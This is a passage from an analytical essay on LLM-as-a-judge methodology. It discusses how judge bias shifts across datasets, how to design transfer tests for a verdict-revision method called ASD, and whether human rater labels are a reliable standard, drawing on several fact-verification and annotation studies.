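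The researchers labelled 9.5 per cent of those claims as unsupported. GPT-4o marked 3.8 per cent as unsupported, a signed gap of about +5.7 points. GPT-6-Astra, a newer OpenAI model, marked 13.5 per cent as unsupported, a gap of about −4 points.

Differences in the targets' accuracy can't explain the reversal. The researchers rejected an average of 17.5 claims and GPT-4o rejected seven, so GPT-4o missed at least 60 per cent of the claims they rejected. If it had also missed 60 per cent of Jais's wrong short answers on the other real-world tables, it would have scored Jais at about 70 per cent. It scored Jais at 26 per cent, five points below the raters' score.

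Several differences between the tasks might explain this. The AraTable judges had a short reference answer, so they could reject a reply for any difference in wording. In the data-centre study, GPT-4o had longer passages to search for support and may have mistaken a passage on the right subject for support. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, so family bias is also possible.

Gemini 3 Flash, like GPT-4o, changes direction between datasets. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models judged one another's replies. On MT-Bench's general questions, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge, about 0.8 points above the panel's average on a ten-point scale. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, it was one of the harshest, about 0.2 points below average on a five-point scale. These gaps are relative to the other judges, with no human scores for comparison.

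With ASD, 4O mostly became more lenient in the second round. If it did the same on a task where it already accepted too much, ASD would move its judgments further from those of human raters.

### The same judge on different datasets

Pavlíček and colleagues' main experiment kept one judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and changed the claims and the evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with a single search:

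| Dataset | Small collections of relevant evidence | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0 | 62.0 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0 | 36.0 |

Even with the evidence at hand, accuracy differed by 16 points between FEVER and AVeriTeC. Accuracy on AVeriTeC was 65 per cent, which is lower than the 66 per cent that answering "refuted" every time would score.

What a second look could achieve depends on why the judge was wrong. With the small collections, the system made 62 errors on claims that had reference evidence, and in 56 of them the judge had all of that evidence in front of it. Rereading could in principle correct those errors. With the full collections it made 90 errors, but the judge had the complete reference evidence in only 20. In 68 others at least some of it was missing. (For AVeriTeC, "complete" in the full collections means only that the judge had a passage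 from every cited page.)

Another passage may occasionally have been enough. But a step like ASD, which revises verdicts without adding evidence, could correct most of those 68 errors only by guessing. AraTable resembles the easier condition because the judges always had the reference answer.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) provides a wider comparison, using LLM-AggreFact's 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. The judge decides whether a supplied document supports each claim, and human labels are the standard. Hobbs and Hinson compare their own commercial system with the models it uses, including a decision model they call Reader A. Their system asks two or three models further questions about each claim and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. In this test the system had no evidence beyond the document, so its procedure is fairly similar to revising a verdict without new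 evidence.

The gaps below follow from their counts of claims and error rates:

| Dataset | Supported, by human labels | Reader A's gap | Full system's gap | Reader A's balanced accuracy | Full system's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 23% | +13.6 | +10.3 | 88.0 | 90.6 |
| WiCE | 31% | +7.8 | −3.9 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 51% | +0.2 | −10.6 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| LFQA | 59% | +7.1 | −1.3 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
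| ExpertQA | 80% | −14.4 | −23.7 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 90% | +4.1 | −0.2 | 67.1 | 76.5 |

Reader A's gap ranges from 14 points too low to 14 points too high across datasets. Some of this variation comes from differences in the share of supported claims, but Reader A's error rates also changed. It caught 84 per cent of the unsupported claims on one dataset and only 37 per cent on another.

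On AggreFact-XSum, Reader A's errors almost entirely cancelled out. It accepted 286 of the 558 claims and human annotators accepted 285, but it was wrong on about 135.

The full system caught more unsupported claims than Reader A on all 11 datasets and kept fewer supported ones on ten. This extra strictness helped where Reader A had been too lenient. Average balanced accuracy rose from 77.9 to 79.5, with gains on six datasets and losses on five. The gap shrank on eight datasets and grew on three. On WiCE the gap halved while balanced accuracy fell by almost four points, so a team that looked only at totals would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked.

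ASD has the same weakness to the extent that a judge tends to change its verdicts in one direction when it reconsiders. *Jagged Judges* also found that how often judges change their verdicts depends on the dataset.

### Designing a transfer test

A proper test would start by settling the rubric, prompts, model versions and number of conflicts per prompt on one dataset, such as AraTable's Wikipedia tables, and then freezing them. Before the freeze, the team would have to replace rules that make sense only for Arabic tables, such as rejecting names in other languages, with general ones.

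Small changes to a prompt can matter more than ASD itself. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), worked examples that mostly showed accepted answers pushed a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. Examples that mostly showed rejections didn't lower it. The result depends heavily on one set of examples, though a test with a single example found an effect in the same direction.

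Agreement with people also depends on the rubric. The judges that Mukherjee and colleagues tested agreed with people much better on task quality than on two more subjective rubrics, even for the same answers. If a team rewrote the prompt or rubric for each dataset, it couldn't tell whether ASD had carried over or the new wording had improved agreement.

The test datasets should be new to the team. Han and Kim fixed their judges, instructions and sample before the evaluation and extracted its human labels only afterwards. They also kept all items from the same article or conversation together when they split the data into development and evaluation sets. Several datasets are needed because, in their results, rewriting disputed clauses clearly raised agreement among judges only on the news summaries.

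Hobbs and Hinson froze their system and ran it once on each test claim. It scored 80.1 on the claims they had used to build it, 79.3 on a fresh development batch and 79.5 on the test. These similar scores suggest that its performance carries over to new claims, but all the claims came from the same 11 datasets, so we don't know how it would do on another dataset. A good set for testing ASD would include short answers with references in other languages, and then harder tasks such as checking claims against documents.

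Each judge should reconsider its verdicts with each of the others as its peer. Four judges give 12 combinations of judge and peer. If they grade 1,000 answers and every pair disagrees on 15 per cent, the first round takes 4,000 calls, and the second takes another 600 with three conflicts per prompt. This is affordable, since Han and Kim paid about $237 for the nearly 130,000 requests in their evaluation. Collecting human verdicts would probably cost far more, which is a reason to start with datasets that already have them.

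Every conflict also needs a re-ask control, in which the judge receives its original grading prompt again. Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge the same requests twice, with random word choice turned off, and 20 of 293 verdicts still changed. On the full collections, 32 verdicts changed, of which 11 became right and 10 became wrong, and accuracy on the individual datasets moved by two to five points.

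Without such a control, it's easy to credit a procedure with changes it didn't cause. Pavlíček and colleagues tested two methods that let the system search again before judging. With the small collections, 22 verdicts switched between correct and incorrect under these methods, but in 21 of those cases the judge had received exactly the same request as it had without the extra searching. A team testing ASD should therefore subtract the control's corrective and corrupting revisions from ASD's. The test should also include reconsideration without a peer label, the control that the AraTable study lacked.

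The results should include the verdicts on individual answers. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four corrections for a judge that scored too low. All four brought its average to within 0.08 points of the reference average, but giving every answer the reference average as its score would also achieve this, so a close average doesn't show that individual scores are accurate. For each combination of dataset, target model, judge and peer, a team should report how many answers the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected before and after ASD, and the number of revisions in each direction.

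The team also needs enough revisions to detect an effect. Pavlíček and colleagues calculate that, for a result to be statistically significant, corrections must outnumber corruptions by at least 10 if there are 20 changes and by at least 12 if there are 30. A judge that grades 600 answers, disagrees with its peer on 15 per cent of them and revises a third of those makes 30 changes, so the smallest significant improvement would be 12 answers, or two percentage points. On 75 answers it would make about four changes, and no result could be significant.

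Finally, the team should decide in advance what counts as success on each dataset. The overall average can rise even when performance falls on several datasets, as happened with Hobbs and Hinson's system.

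## Are the human raters the right target?

The AraTable study measures every gap against the human raters' verdicts, which it treats as correct. If the raters made a mistake, a judge that gave the right verdict counts as wrong, and its score improves if it switches to the raters' verdict.

AraTable's nine raters worked in three groups. The first group marked every answer, the second reviewed those verdicts, and the third reviewed them again and gave the final verdicts. Raters saw the target models only as numbers, so they couldn't favour one by name.

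Reviewing in sequence gives every answer a single agreed verdict. Later groups can fix slips and make sure everyone applies a rule the same way. But a reviewer who starts from someone else's verdict doesn't judge independently, so the process can't measure how often two careful groups would agree if they worked separately. That figure would help interpret the results, because after ASD, 4O still scored Llama two points lower than the human raters did on both larger datasets. If two separate groups of people would also have differed by two points, the remaining gap may not need correcting.

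Counting the verdicts that reviewers changed wouldn't show how many mistakes the first group made. If the reviewers changed 2 verdicts in 100, the first group might have made two mistakes and the reviewers caught both, or it might have made ten and they caught two. The raters' identical totals for Jais's short and full answers are a good sign of careful work, but raters who all misread a rule the same way would also produce identical totals.

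### When the label is wrong

When human raters and a model disagree, the human raters are sometimes wrong. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, a system that splits a long reply into individual facts and checks each one with a language model and web searches. SAFE gave the same label as human annotators on 72.0 per cent of 16,011 facts. The researchers rechecked a random sample of 100 disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76 of them. At that rate, about a fifth of the human labels would be wrong. The researchers were judging their own system, so the true figure may be lower.

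SAFE is now mainly of historical interest. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduced a checker that was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on claims from AI-written research reports.

Some wrong labels are simple mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives the example of a claim that the British government and the National Health Service had set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital. The source text states this in its first sentence, but the dataset labeled the claim as inconsistent with the text. Experts corrected the label after a language model's prediction flagged it as a possible error.

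Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such errors in 1,749 items from 14 fact-verification benchmarks. They ran four language models on every item and picked out 344 where a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed three automatic checks. People then inspected those items and found that 117 had wrong labels (6.7 per cent of all 1,749), 159 were ambiguous (9.1 per cent), and the models were clearly wrong on only the remaining 68.

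Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second place to fifth, behind larger models that it had seemed to beat.

This method can find a wrong label only if a model disagrees with it. Any annotator's mistake that all four models repeated stayed in the data, so 6.7 per cent is a minimum. The method can also favour the models. Suppose a judge disagrees with the labels on 15 per cent of items, and adjudicators settle those conflicts by tossing a coin. Half of the disputed labels change to the judge's verdict, so its measured accuracy rises from 85 to 92.5 per cent, even though a coin toss gives no information about which verdict is correct.

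Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two people settle 141 cases in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or both disagreed with a dataset's label. The labels recorded whether a news summary contained anything that its article didn't support. When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71 per cent) on the QAGS-C dataset and 55 of 63 (87 per cent) on SummEval.

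The models did best when they objected to something. When both found an unsupported detail in a summary that the original annotators had passed, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both passed a summary that the annotators had rejected, the adjudicators agreed with the models in only 27 of 40. Apparently the annotators missed real errors more often than they marked errors that weren't there.

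The adjudicators were two of the researchers, who saw the label and both models' reasons before deciding. They also used their own definitions of an unsupported detail. If they still disagreed after a discussion, they settled the case by a majority vote that included the two models' original verdicts. The models' verdicts therefore helped determine whether the models had been right, and these figures probably overstate how often they were.

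### Errors that people miss

Missed errors were far more common in a study of medical answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) split chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases into short sections. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. They unanimously found an error in only six of the 1,741 sections that contained factual claims.

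Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 doubtful sections to two kinds of adjudicator, medical experts and fact-checkers. Going by the medical experts' decisions, a typical first annotator had caught 21 per cent of the errors and GPT-5 had caught 71 per cent. Going by the fact-checkers' decisions, the figures were 20 and 80 per cent.

Without the adjudicators, GPT-5 would have appeared to be wrong about nearly every error it reported. Only 2 per cent of those errors counted as real under the first annotators' unanimous labels, compared with 90 per cent after adjudication.

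GPT-5's reports helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw, and this raised its score. But new runs of GPT-5 and Gemini, which had no part in choosing the sections, also caught far more errors than a single annotator. The adjudicators weren't fully reliable either, as two medical experts who judged the same section agreed 81 per cent of the time, and two fact-checkers only 67 per cent.

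Even specialists make many mistakes when they work alone. Huang and colleagues asked researchers with PhD-level expertise to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly.

The specialists did much better as reviewers. Whenever a model disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had reached 90.9 per cent. The models also became stronger from round to round, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the format.

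This is mildly encouraging for AraTable, whose second and third groups were reviewers too. AraTable's raters also had a much easier job than people reading long medical answers, who can skim past a mistake. It is hard to miss "Paris" when the reference answer is "Rome", so the AraTable raters' error rate was probably low.

However, the gaps left after ASD are also small, with a mean absolute value of 0.8 points. If the raters were wrong on 1 per cent of answers, about 31 of the 3,075 verdicts would be wrong. Rater errors could therefore explain the remaining gaps as easily as errors by the judge.

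### When the judge is more accurate than the raters

In a Google DeepMind study, an AI rater was clearly more accurate than the human raters. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a Gemini model with web search check 1,918 sentences from chatbot replies. The AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of them, individual human raters on 75.1 per cent, and a majority vote of each sentence's human raters, typically five or six people, on 80.6 per cent.

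Aligning this AI rater with the human raters would make it worse. If it matched their majority vote on every sentence, the signed gap would be zero and item-level agreement would be perfect, but its accuracy would fall by seven points.

The experiment measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact verification, who had labelled each sentence. So the AI rater agreed with the trained raters' verdict more often than the untrained raters did. A team in this position could still align its judge with people, as long as it chose trained ones. Practice also helped, and in a later round individual raters from the original pool reached 82.7 per cent accuracy without assistance.

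The untrained raters were also useful where the AI rater was unsure. On the 280 sentences with the lowest AI confidence, their majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI rater. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. When two judges conflict, a team could likewise send the answer to people instead of back to the judges. In the example of 100 answers and 14 conflicts, that would take 14 human verdicts.

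People who see a verdict before giving their own may follow it too readily. On the uncertain sentences, raters who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone caused no statistically clear harm. Showing search results and quotations without a verdict worked best, raising accuracy from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent. AraTable's later groups started from an earlier group's verdicts, so they may have missed some mistakes for the same reason.

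ASD can therefore bring a judge closer to the raters while making it less accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. The raters catch only a fifth of the wrong answers, as Cecil and Freedman's first annotators did, so they reject 4 and accept the rest. A judge rejects those 4 and 12 more of the wrong answers, and accepts the rest. The judge is right on 96 answers and the raters on 84, but its signed gap is −12 points because it accepts 12 fewer answers than they do.

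Now suppose a lenient peer disputes the 12 rejections that the raters didn't make, and the judge withdraws them all. The gap closes and item-level agreement reaches 100 per cent. By the raters' labels, all 12 revisions were corrective, but the judge has gone from 4 mistakes to 16. A second round that reversed these changes would make the judge much more accurate and reopen the 12-point gap.

4O mostly became more lenient during ASD, so its scores alone can't rule out this pattern. But ASD also brought 4O's scores for the short and full versions of Jais's answers closer together, and that improvement doesn't depend on the human verdicts.

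### Who decides what the rubric means?

There is a good argument that the raters can't be wrong about some of these verdicts, because their practice determines what the rubric means. For example, AraTable's rule about Arabic names is a decision about what to reward, so a judge that accepts "Rome" in English doesn't show that the human verdicts are wrong. Similarly, the written rule doesn't settle whether 4.50 per cent matches 4.51 per cent, so the best evidence of what it means is how the raters applied it.

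Jain and colleagues accept a version of this argument for human preferences, where they call people "definitionally more accurate" than AI, but they don't extend it to facts. Yet factual grading also involves choices that the facts don't settle. About a tenth of the ambiguous items that Seo and colleagues found were disputes about numerical precision, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a claim that gives 1000. They put the ambiguous items in a separate set instead of correcting the labels.

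Some apparent label errors are disagreements about the rubric. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts recheck parts of an older dataset, MedExpert, where GPT-5 had reported errors that the original annotators hadn't marked. The experts confirmed 78 per cent of these errors. One confirmed error was a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a prenatal test. MedExpert's annotation focused on mistakes that could harm patients, so its annotators may have noticed this one and reasonably ignored it. For this reason, Cecil and Freedman warn against reading their result as an audit of MedExpert.

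Replacing the raters with a program doesn't avoid the problem. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested judges of AI agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They scored the judges against a program that compares an agent's calls with a reference sequence. One person checked 480 of the program's scores on difficult tasks and disagreed with 35. In about 16 of those, the agent had supplied an extra argument that the tool's specification allowed but the reference didn't contain. The program deducted marks for this and the person didn't, so the disagreement was over what should count as correct, not over what the agent had done.

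Verma and colleagues also ranked six judges twice, first by how closely they matched the program and then by how closely they matched the human verdicts. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. QwQ-32B fell from first in the program ranking to third in the human one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from last to second.

That result is weaker than it looks. Without Claude, the correlation among the other five judges would be 0.80, and the program's scores for the bottom four judges were within a point of one another. The numbers are also inconsistent, because changing 35 of 480 scores could lower a judge's agreement by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six judges fell by more than that, one by 10.2. The person who did the checking had also seen the program's scores first. The disputes over extra arguments are better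 evidence than the correlation that the choice of standard matters.

The raters have authority over the rubric, but they can still get individual verdicts wrong. A rater who misreads a name, or accepts 4.50 per cent in one place and rejects it in another, has made a mistake. Independent verdicts help to separate such mistakes from interpretations of the rubric. If several people working alone all reject 4.50 per cent, they share a convention that the judge should learn. If they split evenly, the rule is unclear. If only one disagrees, that person may have made a mistake. AraTable's agreed verdicts don't show which of these happened.

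To tell them apart, new raters who haven't seen any earlier verdict could grade the answers on which Qwen or 4O still disagreed with the human verdicts after ASD. They would also grade a random sample of undisputed answers, mixed in with the others, to reveal mistakes that the judges and the original raters share. The team could then correct the slips. If the new raters split over what a rule means, the team would have to choose a meaning and write it into the rubric before people or models grade those answers again.
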